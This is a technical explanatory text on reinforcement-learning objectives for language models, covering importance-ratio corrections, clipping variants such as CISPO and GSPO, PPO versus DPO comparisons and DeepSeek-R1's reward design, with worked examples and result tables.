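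Suppose the generation software gave a sampled token a probability of 0.40, the training software gives it 0.52 with the same weights, and the policy gives it 0.60 after a few updates. (The software gap is exaggerated for clarity.) The ratio of the policy's probability to the one used in sampling is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, which is the product of a software mismatch of 0.52 / 0.40 = 1.30 and a change from training of 0.60 / 0.52 ≈ 1.15.

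### Masking wrong answers the policy has moved away from

Trainers often recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software, which leaves only the 1.15 in the importance ratio. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead defines π_old as the probability that the generation software returned, so its ratio is the full 1.5. The rest of the objective is close to the original GRPO, with token-level clipping and division by response length, but the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean.

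DeepSeek then adds a mask M, which multiplies the clipped term for every token of a response. M is 0 if both of these hold, and 1 otherwise:

Â < 0 and (1/|y|) Σ_t log( π_old(y_t | s_t) / π_θ(y_t | s_t) ) > δ

The second condition uses an estimate of the current policy's per-token KL divergence from the old policy, and the developer sets the threshold δ. The KL penalty towards the reference model still applies to a masked response.

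The mask applies in different cases from clipping. Suppose a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and δ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration. If every token's probability has fallen by 15 per cent, every ratio is 0.85 and clipping at 0.8 removes nothing. But the average log-ratio of old to current probability is 0.16, which is above δ, so the mask drops the whole response. If instead ten tokens have fallen to a twentieth of their old probability and the others haven't changed, the average is only 0.03. The mask then keeps the response, and clipping removes the ten tokens.

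Neither rule limits the coefficient of a bad token whose probability has risen sharply. Such a token has a negative log-ratio, which makes the response less likely to cross the threshold.

The mask exempts correct answers, however far the policy has moved. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. Another reason may be that raising the probability of a correct answer favors something known to be good, whereas lowering the probability of a wrong one doesn't control where that probability goes, as likelihood displacement in DPO showed. DeepSeek says the mask improved stability in some training scenarios that were otherwise unstable, but gives no curves or scores.

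### Replaying experts and sampling cut-offs

The second measure, Keep Routing, records which experts each token used during generation and forces the training software to use the same ones. Without it, a gradient step may adjust experts that were not used to generate the token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this measure crucial for stability and says it has been in use since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, but again gives no figures.

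Zheng and colleagues provide evidence for a similar technique, Routing Replay. In a 48-layer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 10 per cent of the experts active for a given response changed after each gradient update. In their training curves, GRPO didn't converge normally on this model unless the trainer replayed the old policy's routing. That makes DeepSeek's claim credible. Routing Replay uses extra memory and communication, and Zheng and colleagues argue that it can also limit what the model learns, because the policy has to keep using routes that an earlier version chose.

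The third measure, Keep Sampling Mask, corrects a mismatch caused by top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. This keeps very unlikely tokens out of the responses. In the three-answer example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a p of 0.8 excludes C, so the generation software picks A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. If the training software still counts all three answers, it gives B a probability of 0.30, and B's ratio is 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8 before any update, already at the edge of the clipping range. Keep Sampling Mask stores the list of excluded tokens and applies it in training too, so B has a probability of 0.375 in both places and its ratio is 1.

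DeepSeek reports that combining top-p sampling with this mask kept the model's responses in a consistent language during training, but it gives no measurement of how often the language changed without this combination.

### Capping the weight instead of dropping the token

MiniMax attributed its poor results with GRPO to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often appear where a model reconsiders its reasoning, and the base model gave them low probabilities. After the first update, these words' probability ratios tended to exceed the upper limit, so clipping removed their gradients for the remaining updates on that batch. DAPO's wider upper limit helped less when each batch was used for 16 updates.

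MiniMax's alternative is CISPO, short for clipped importance sampling policy optimization. It maximises

(1 / Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t sg( clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ) Â_i log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t})

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that the trainer treats the weight as a fixed number. The coefficient is therefore the clipped ratio times the advantage, and it never becomes zero just because the ratio is too high. MiniMax set no effective lower limit and tuned only the upper one.

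The table gives the coefficient for the token with a ratio of 1.5 and for one with a ratio of 0.5 when ε is 0.2.

| | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.5, PPO and GRPO | 0 | −1.5 |
| Ratio 1.5, CISPO | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Ratio 0.5, PPO and GRPO | +0.5 | 0 |
| Ratio 0.5, CISPO | +0.5 | −0.5 |

CISPO still updates the token's probability in the two cases where PPO and GRPO clip it. It also limits the update in the case that PPO doesn't clip, so a bad token whose probability has grown fivefold gets a weight of −1.2 instead of −5. The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, but MiniMax accepts this bias to reduce noise.

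To test this, MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics data. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many. CISPO also used DAPO's length penalty and its replacement of uninformative groups, so the clipping rule is the main difference between those two methods, but the gain over GRPO could partly come from the borrowed parts. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Khatri and colleagues compared recent algorithms in 2025 and found that CISPO reached the highest performance in the long run.

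CISPO alone didn't make training stable. As MiniMax raised M1's length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of long responses degenerated into garbled text. MiniMax attributed this to wrong answers, which grew longer faster than correct ones, so negative gradients accumulated near the end. Its fixes included stopping repetitive responses early, changing how it averaged the loss, and lowering CISPO's upper limit.

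### One ratio for the whole response

Alibaba's Qwen team took the opposite view, that ratios for single tokens are too noisy to use at all. In Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a response has one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

s_i = ( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|)

GSPO then maximises the average of min( s_i Â_i , clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i ). Every token in a response has the same coefficient, and clipping removes whole responses.

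Averaging over the response keeps s_i very close to 1, so the clipping limits have to be tight. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. Suppose the token with a ratio of 1.5 is in a 1,000-token response and no other token's probability has changed. Then s_i is exp(0.405 / 1,000) = 1.000405, just over the upper limit. If the advantage is +1, all 1,000 tokens lose their gradient because of that one token, but if it is −1, they all keep a coefficient of about −1, before division by length. In a 2,000-token response, s_i would be 1.0002 and nothing would be clipped.

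On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, GSPO scored higher than GRPO with the same compute on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. GRPO had the help of Routing Replay, which GSPO did not need to train stably. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise.

The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that an importance weight needs many samples from one distribution, while GRPO has only one at each position. But a weight can be right on average across a batch even with one sample per context. GSPO's ratio isn't the correct weight for a response either, because it takes a root of the product of the token ratios, and the correct weight is the product itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*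 (2025) tested GSPO without the weight but with the clipping, also on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with those of standard GSPO. GSPO's benefit therefore probably comes almost entirely from discarding responses whose probability has changed too much since they were sampled, rather than from reweighting the others.

This makes GSPO closer to DeepSeek-V3.2 than it looks from the formulas. The average in DeepSeek's mask is −log s_i, so the mask applies to a wrong answer when s_i falls below exp(−δ). GSPO's lower limit has the same effect. DeepSeek adds the mask to token-level clipping, whereas GSPO replaces token-level clipping and also has an upper limit for correct answers.

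Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the generation software's probabilities directly, since errors on single tokens should largely average out. But their clipping range is so narrow that if the log-probabilities from the generation and training software differed by an average of 0.0005 per token, a response would fall outside it before the first update.

### Separating the sampling policy from the clipping anchor

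A single π_old in the denominator both corrects for which policy generated the samples and serves as the baseline from which clipping measures change. In the running example, the ratio of 1.5 exceeds the limit of 1.2, so PPO's clipping removes the token's gradient when the advantage is +1. Training has raised the token's probability by only 15 per cent, and most of the ratio's rise above 1 comes from a software mismatch.

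Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed for this problem, gives the mismatch its own weight:

w_t = min( π_old^train(y_t | s_t) / π_old^gen(y_t | s_t) , C )

Both probabilities come from the same old weights, one from the training software and one from the generation software. C caps the weight so that a few badly matched tokens can't dominate the batch, and there is no lower limit. Lambert shows how it combines with PPO or GRPO:

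w_t × min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where ρ_t now compares the policy with the old policy inside the training software. With C = 2, the example token has a weight of 1.30 and a ratio of 1.15, which is inside the clipping range. Its coefficient is +1.5 or −1.5, depending on the advantage, so it no longer vanishes when the advantage is positive.

Yao and colleagues report better results with the correction on Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model. The later paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the correction improved ordinary 16-bit training, and that training stayed stable even when the generation software used more heavily compressed weights. Several open-source training libraries have adopted the method. A stricter variant called IcePop drops tokens whose mismatch ratio is outside a range, 0.5 to 5 by default.

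Decoupled PPO applies the same separation to old weights as well as different software. Its three policies are the one that sampled the response, π_samp, an anchor for clipping, π_prox, and the policy in training. The objective is the average of

(π_prox / π_samp) × min( (π_θ / π_prox) Â_t , clip(π_θ / π_prox, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

The anchor is a recent snapshot of the policy, which the trainer refreshes separately from the sampler. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) traces the idea to work by Hilton and colleagues in 2022. Suppose the policy from ten updates ago gave a good token a probability of 0.30, and the current policy gives it 0.40. Ordinary PPO starts with a ratio of 1.33 and drops the token before the current batch has changed the policy. With the anchor set to the current weights, the clipping ratio starts at 1. According to the documentation of verl, a widely used training library,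 samples can then come from different workers, stored responses or stale checkpoints.

AReaL, an asynchronous training system from 2025, relies on decoupled PPO because a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. When new weights arrive, it interrupts generation, recomputes the stored intermediate results and continues each response with the new weights. It also limits how many new responses it starts, so that none becomes too stale. *Relax* (2026) cites a training speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, but this figure is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the contribution of the separate anchor.

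Other systems reduce the staleness instead. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each generator finish its current minibatch before loading new weights, so no response mixes versions, and unmodified GRPO works if the delay is small enough. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay during generation from the delay while a response waits for the trainer, and rejects responses based on both. On mathematics problems, this filtering improved validation results over unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time saved by training asynchronously.

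Weighting doesn't remove every effect of a mismatch. A coefficient that is the same for every token should add nothing to the gradient on average, but the proof assumes that the samples come from the policy itself. Suppose the training software gives B a probability of 0.30 and the generation software samples it with probability 0.34. If every answer has an advantage of +1, no answer deserves more probability than before, yet the average slope on B's logit is 0.34 − 0.30 = +0.04. The policy drifts towards the generation software's probabilities. A method called score centering calculates this average at each token and subtracts it:

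Â_t × ( ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t) − Σ_v π_gen(v | s_t) ∇log π_θ(v | s_t) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much space, so implementations store the most probable tokens and approximate the rest. Lambert writes that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it, which is hard to check.

### Large runs in 2026

DeepSeek-V4 uses custom low-level routines to prevent the software mismatch. They are designed to make training and generation produce bit-for-bit identical results, whatever else is in the batch. Where they succeed, the mismatch ratio is exactly 1 and needs no correction. The policy still differs from the old policy because of updates and delays.

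The system saves each token as the model generates it, so a response interrupted by a hardware failure or a higher-priority job can resume where it stopped. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would bias the training data toward short responses, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

DeepSeek still used GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier models, to train specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. It no longer uses reinforcement learning to combine them. In V3.2, a final GRPO stage had mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. V4 replaces it with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes responses and learns to match more than ten specialists on them:

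loss = Σ_i w_i KL(π_θ ‖ π_{E_i})

Here π_{E_i} is a specialist and w_i is its weight. The specialists take the reference model's place in the KL term, but the objective has no reward term to move the student away from them. *DeepSeek-V4* computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. Earlier work used only the sampled token's log-ratio as an advantage, which gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

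Other companies handle the ratio in different ways. MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models, with the lower limit at zero, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The Qwen team, which had used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, later developed SAPO, another method for unstable token ratios. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) links SAPO to Qwen3-VL, a model that also takes images as input.

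## PPO, DPO and GRPO compared on the same data

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in three main ways: it trains on fresh samples from the policy, scores them with a separate reward model, and uses a different loss. Any of these could explain why one method does better. The main comparisons of 2024 changed all three at once. Later experiments with online DPO, which trains on the policy's own responses, changed fewer at a time.

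### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic conversations that Rafailov and colleagues had used. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A different reward model, not used in training, scored the results. The supervised model averaged 0.53, DPO 0.61, iterative DPO 0.68 and PPO 0.72, so iterative DPO closed over 60 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO. Human raters preferred PPO to DPO in 45 per cent of comparisons and DPO to PPO in 29 per cent. They preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 38 per cent and iterative DPO to PPO in 33 per cent. GPT-4 also favoured PPO in both comparisons, but agreed with the human raters in only about 60 per cent of cases.

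PPO's lead was larger in programming. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4 per cent after PPO. It solved only 3.2 per cent after iterative DPO, and after ordinary DPO it wrote meaningless code and solved none. PPO and iterative DPO both used test cases for feedback, so a faulty reward model can't explain the difference between them.

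Tuning might explain some of the difference between PPO and DPO. On APPS, another programming set, the team's first version of PPO cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4. For DPO, the team reports only a search over batch sizes and a test of three values of β, so better settings might have helped DPO too.

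The problem with the safety comparison is that Xu and colleagues' main results table compares models trained on different data. The SafeRLHF dataset labels each response as safe or unsafe. They trained PPO on all the pairs, but DPO only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. An appendix gives results for both methods on matching data, with helpfulness measured relative to a published model.

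| Training pairs | DPO helpfulness | DPO safe responses | PPO helpfulness | PPO safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO does better in the first two rows and worse in the third, where the responses in the remaining pairs are ranked only by safety and the PPO model often refuses to answer. The starting models also differed because the DPO runs had extra supervised training on safe responses.

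*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a fairer test, with a search over settings for both methods. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same five preference datasets. DPO trained directly on the pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on them. PPO did better on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but that lead came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe and DPO did so by more.

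These PPO runs took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The 0.7 points therefore come from some mix of fresh samples, the reward model and the rest of PPO's loss, including its value model. Generating responses took over 95 per cent of PPO's training time, and DPO skips this step.

The same experiments show how much the other choices mattered. The starting model averaged 56.8.

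| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO, from the worst of 14 datasets to the best | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| PPO, from a 13- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| PPO with the larger reward model, adding mathematics and coding prompts | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Picking the best of 16 responses from the supervised model raised scores by 10.3 points with the larger reward model, compared with 5.8 with the smaller one. But little of this advantage carried over to PPO, where the improvement came mostly from grade-school mathematics.

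### What changes when DPO samples from the policy

In online DPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a reward model or verifier scores them. The trainer makes a preference pair from a high-scoring and a low-scoring response and applies the usual DPO loss.

DPO thus gains an outside scorer and a sampling policy. The sampling policy resembles PPO's old policy, but its probabilities don't appear in the loss, so there is no importance ratio and no clipping. DPO still has no value model. The scorer is used only to choose the pair, so the size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the loss.

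Sampling from the policy addresses a weakness of fixed pairs. In the three-answer example, a dataset that compared only A and B allowed DPO to put 99 per cent of the probability on C. An online trainer would sample C almost every time, and the verifier would score it 0. With eight samples per prompt, about one group in twenty would also contain B, and the trainer could then form a pair that prefers B to C. With β = 1, the coefficient on that pair would be 0.996, out of a maximum of 1, because the implicit reward ranks C far above B.

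### Offline, semi-online and online DPO against GRPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied s, the number of policy updates between refreshes of the sampling policy's weights. Online DPO used s = 1, semi-online DPO used values from 5 to 100, and offline DPO sampled everything from the starting model. GRPO also used s = 1, with one update per batch.

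All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a verifier checked final answers. For open-ended requests, the runs used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. Offline DPO used the same scorers to form its pairs, which keeps the source of the labels constant in the comparison with online DPO.

The table gives accuracy on Math500 and scores on two open-ended benchmarks, each scored by two AI judges. The mathematics and open-ended results come from separate training runs.

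| | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

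Online DPO beat offline DPO in every column, and the gap was usually much larger than the one between online DPO and GRPO. The sampling policy didn't have to be very recent, since semi-online DPO with s = 100 scored 58.9 on Math500, as good as online DPO. This is useful in practice because the trainer can generate all the responses for those 100 updates in parallel.

The open-ended runs isolate the effect of fresh samples better than the mathematics runs, because they kept the reference model frozen for every version of DPO. In mathematics, the online and semi-online runs updated the reference model along with the sampling policy, but the offline run did not. Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from the starting model, which could explain part of the gain over the offline run.

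Even in the open-ended runs, online training used more distinct samples as well as fresher ones. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, 1,500 steps go through the prompts 48 times. An online run generates new responses on each pass, while the offline run reuses those it generated at the start. A fairer offline run would have as many different pairs, all sampled from the starting model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) tested related explanations and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap on its own. Policies trained offline were better at telling which response in a pair was preferred but worse at generating good responses.

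The comparison between online DPO and GRPO mostly tests the loss, but other settings differed too. On mathematics, β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and only DPO refreshed its reference model. GRPO also learned from every response in a group, while DPO used only two. To check whether this last difference mattered, Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. This did not substantially change performance, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to this version.

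The reference model mattered more. When the team kept it frozen during online DPO on mathematics, responses became extremely short and the reward fell. The starting model's shorter answers were more often correct, so the preferred response in many pairs was the shorter one, and the policy learned to make its responses too short. Adding a supervised term for the preferred responses, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, did not help, but those responses weren't losing much probability in these runs anyway.

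### What the AI judges and reward model hide

On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 5 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but 4 points lower with GPT-4o as the judge. Both judges scored the same two models, so this benchmark can't show which loss is better. Online and semi-online DPO scored higher than offline DPO with both judges.

They may still have rewarded style as well as substance. Athene-RM-8B tends to favour long responses, and the online policies learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues partly countered this by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2 has its own length correction. But the model trained online on open-ended requests got worse at mathematics even as its scores from AI judges rose, falling from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500.

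Training on both kinds of prompt at once avoided this loss. The resulting model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, close to or above the models trained on one kind alone. When the team trained on one kind after the other, the order mattered. Finishing with open-ended requests gave 78.8 on AlpacaEval 2 but only 33.3 on Math500, while finishing with mathematics gave 71.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 54.7 on Math500.

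### Which comparison tests which explanation

| Comparison | Fresh samples | Scorer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO, both 2024 studies | differ | differ | differ |
| DPO and iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues | differ | differ | same |
| Iterative DPO and PPO on code, Xu and colleagues | differ | same | differ |
| PPO with two sizes of reward model, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | same | differ | same |
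| Offline and online DPO on open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues | differ | same | same |
| Online DPO and GRPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | same | same | differ |

The evidence is strongest that fresh samples matter. The loss seems to matter less once DPO and GRPO both train on the policy's own responses, although Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model. Their result also doesn't show the effect of PPO's value model, because neither online DPO nor GRPO has one. The large gap between iterative DPO and PPO on code might come from the loss, the value model, staler samples or poor tuning.

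The benefit of a separate reward model is the hardest to isolate. Changing the reward model's size tests how good it needs to be, but not whether DPO needs one. None of these comparisons tested that by running DPO twice on the same fixed responses, once with human labels and once with labels from a reward model.

### GRPO with two responses

Some of the similarity between online DPO and GRPO follows from their gradients. Suppose GRPO samples two responses and one is correct. The rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With one gradient step per batch, no KL penalty and no division by length, the update is

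½ ( ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) )

DPO's update has the same difference in brackets, multiplied by βσ(r̂_l − r̂_w) instead of GRPO's ½. If the reference model is a fresh copy of the policy, this factor is β/2, so DPO's update is β times GRPO's. With a frozen reference model, DPO gives less and less weight to pairs as the policy learns them, while GRPO's weight stays at ½.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) describes GRPO as "secretly" DPO for this reason. Its argument assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that each group contains both, and it leaves out the KL penalty. It also relies on a broad definition of a contrastive loss, which lets every token have its own coefficient. The original GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which gives tokens in the shorter response more weight. Standard DPO weights all tokens equally, so the two updates no longer point in the same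 direction when the lengths differ.

For larger groups, GRPO's contrast between the average correct and average incorrect response equals the average contrast over all correct–incorrect pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a pairwise form of GRPO that keeps the clipping. Truong, Pandey and colleagues also show in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) that DPO and GRPO share a pairwise direction, and use this to justify training tool-using models on pairs of their own attempts.

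In experiments by Wu and colleagues, groups of two kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time. This is surprising if GRPO needs a large group to estimate its baseline accurately. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradients of correct and incorrect responses are correlated, so subtracting one from the other cancels noise. That explanation is doubtful because the policy samples the two responses to a prompt independently, so their gradients are uncorrelated for any one prompt.

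A simpler explanation is that small groups still give the right gradient on average. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of two has one correct and one incorrect response with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging the update above over such groups and multiplying by this probability gives exactly ∇p, the ordinary policy gradient for the success rate. In the three-answer example, this gives the exact slope of 0.21 on B's logit.

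Small groups do lose something on hard questions. For a question that the policy solves 5 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of pairs contain no contrast, compared with 44 per cent of groups of 16. They also lose the extra weight that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives to very hard and very easy questions, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation. Bay and Yearick estimate how many responses GRPO needs to get within a fraction ε of its large-group gradient:

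G ≈ 1 / ( 8ε p(1 − p) )

For ε = 0.05, that is 10 responses when the policy succeeds half the time and about 53 when it succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Small groups may therefore work well on questions of medium difficulty but poorly on the hardest ones.

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, argues that GRPO and DPO are fundamentally different because GRPO's weight on a pair depends on the rest of the group. In a group of two, responses with rewards of 1 and 0 have advantages 2 apart. Adding two responses with rewards of 2 and 3 raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.5 to 1.12 and narrows the gap to 0.89. DPO would treat the pair the same in both groups. This doesn't contradict the result for groups of two, which have no other responses to change the weight.

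Gaikwad compares 33 methods by the algebra of their losses and places ten, including DPO and some online methods, in one equivalence class. The analysis excludes PPO because PPO doesn't use pairs. But methods with the same loss can produce very different models, as offline and online DPO did in Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs.

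## DeepSeek-R1: answer checks and a learned preference reward

DeepSeek used GRPO to train both DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, and an earlier experimental model, R1-Zero, but with different rewards. It rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and correct format. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and, near the end of training, learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes both models, and the longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the appendices.

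### R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model could discover, partly because they often leave out checking and backtracking.

A verifier scored each response 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A second reward, weighted equally, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

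DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of the R1 paper also described a failed attempt to reward individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Step scores had given the best results in DeepSeekMath's experiments, but those experiments used a much smaller model and covered only mathematics.

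The KL weight β was 0.001, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. It generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 minibatches, taking one gradient step on each. It copied the policy into the reference model every 400 steps, because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. The run took 10,400 steps, so it used 650 old policies and 26 reference models.

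Guo and colleagues give a clipping setting only for R1's first GRPO stage, where ε was 10. A good token's probability could therefore grow elevenfold before clipping applied. The lower limit was −9, which no ratio can reach, so clipping never applied to a bad token. They report that a lower ε cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. (Their formula has one ratio for the whole response, but this remark suggests that the training used one per token, as in DeepSeekMath.)

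Neither the reference model nor the clipping constrained the policy much. At this β, the KL term can lower a token's coefficient by at most 0.001. Such weak constraints are reasonable if the reward is reliable, but they offer little protection if it isn't.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although R1-Zero was not rewarded for using them. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy jumped then, so some of the late progress probably came from the longer limit.

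The base model had also seen a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. GRPO may have reinforced a habit of rechecking that the base model already had at low probability.

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and its closing summary gave only the final answer. The reward didn't depend on either, so a correct response that switched languages got the same advantage as a correct one that didn't.

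### A rule for one language

To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and annotators checked the results. The first GRPO stage then added a third reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

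Suppose a group has four responses, all in the right format. Two are correct and two are incorrect. In each pair, one response is entirely in English and the other is 60 per cent English.

| | Correct, all English | Correct, mixed | Wrong, all English | Wrong, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, answer check only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Answer plus language reward | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
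| Advantage with both | +1.30 | +0.56 | −0.56 | −1.30 |

Correctness still matters most here, but on easy questions that the model reliably gets right, a minor reward can determine the whole update. Suppose all four responses are correct and one mixes languages. The answer check gives all four the same reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages, which are +0.58 for the three English responses and −1.73 for the mixed one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same whether the mixed response is 60 or 99 per cent English.

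DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. Adding the reward kept language consistency steady and mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output more readable. A fixed rule can therefore reward a human preference as well as correctness, if someone can write that preference as a formula.

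### Scores at each stage

After the first GRPO stage, DeepSeek sampled responses from the model and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, fine-tuned the base model on the whole set, and ran GRPO again. Some of the scores along the way were:

| | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | First GRPO stage | Second fine-tuning | Second GRPO stage (R1) |
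|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

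The two GRPO stages used almost the same settings, but their largest gains were on different benchmarks. The first, which used only rule-based rewards, raised AIME by 15 points while Arena-Hard fell by almost 4. The second, which included preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points, Arena-Hard by 16.7 and AIME by less than 2. R1's GPQA score stayed below R1-Zero's, so some of the changes that made R1 more pleasant to use may have reduced its accuracy there.

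### The helpfulness and safety reward models

For general prompts, such as requests for writing or advice, DeepSeek had no answer to check. It trained two reward models instead.

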